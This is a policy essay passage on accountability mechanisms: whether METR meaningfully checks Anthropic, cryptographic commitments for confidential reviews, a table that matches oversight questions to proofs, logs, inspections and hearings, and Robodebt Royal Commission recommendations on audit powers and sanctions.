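SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has close social ties to AI companies' staff and shares a building with some of them, has too few people, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. Anthropic has since widened METR's access. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff could use its internal systems almost as freely as its own risk team, and Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish.

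That is a substantial improvement, but the objection about revocable authority remains. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic had declined in September to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but the comparison would be closer if a law gave METR its place inside Anthropic.

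Commitments could make confidential review more trustworthy with very little extra work. Before METR starts reading, the company could compute a separate commitment to each paragraph of the private report and publish the root of a Merkle tree built from them. The public version would then show the open paragraphs, with a commitment in place of each withheld one. Readers could count the withheld paragraphs and confirm that nobody had reworded the rest. If a committee or court later obtained the full text, it could check that METR had read the same text, but it would still have to judge for itself whether METR had reviewed it well.

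### Matching the question to the method

An overseer can save much effort by using proofs and logs for the questions they suit, and inspectors and hearings for the rest. The table shows one possible division, with the legal power each method needs.

| The overseer's question | What answers it | Legal power needed |
|---|---|---|
| Did the registered rule produce this decision? | A proof, or a rerun by a court | A right to demand a proof in any case, with a missing proof counting as a failure |
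| Which rule applied that day, and has anyone changed the record? | A log | A duty to publish the log's root, and no legal effect for unlogged decisions |
| Are the inputs true? | Inspection of original documents, and a check by the decision subject | Access to the agency's files and to records held by others, such as employers |
| How accurate is a learned model, and how does it treat different groups? | A proof on fresh data, using a measure that the regulator chose | Authority to draw real cases and to limit repeat attempts |
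| Is anything wrong that nobody has thought to ask about? | Inspection by a reviewer with confidential access | Access that the decision-maker can't revoke, and a right to publish conclusions |
| Is the rule lawful? | A hearing in court | Orders to open commitments and produce documents |
| Who knew about the problem, and why did they go ahead? | A hearing with witnesses | Power to summon people and question them under oath |

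The table doesn't cover whether the policy is good, because a legislature has to decide that. Legislators can learn from a proof or an inspector what the policy has done.

Before anyone pays for cryptography, someone must also decide whether the rule needs to be secret. A formula for calculating benefit debts, unlike one for selecting tax audits, does not. The Royal Commission recommended that agencies let independent experts examine the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, explain the process in plain language on their websites, and give people a clear way to seek review. It also recommended a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. For Robodebt, a published rule and a log would have done nearly everything that proofs about a secret rule could do.

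Powers to obtain evidence have to cover the people who hold it as well as the files. The Commission wanted the law to require department heads to make their agencies use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman, and to place a matching duty on the public servants under investigation. It also wanted the Ombudsman to have one of the Auditor-General's powers to obtain information, and to keep a log of communications with the agency. For sealed records, a statute should also set a deadline for opening a commitment and a consequence if the decision-maker misses it. A court could then cancel the decision, or presume the missing record to be unfavourable, without proof that somebody destroyed it on purpose.

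The most useful sanction might be one that stops the system. If every decision cites the same registered commitment, a court that finds the rule unlawful can immediately identify all the affected decisions. A statute could then suspend debt collection under those decisions until an appeal is over. Under such a law, a single successful challenge to averaging in 2016 might have halted the whole scheme. A mistaken ruling would also suspend collection of lawful debts, so a higher court would need to be able to lift the suspension quickly. The Commission proposed a narrower rule, that the agency should not pursue a debt while someone is disputing it unless the law expressly allows this. That would protect people who complain but not those who pay because they assume the computer is right.

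Fines work badly against a government agency because taxpayers pay them. The Commission recommended changing the law so that the Public Service Commissioner can investigate former agency heads and make disciplinary declarations against them. Officials would then know that they remain responsible for a scheme they approved even after they leave the job.
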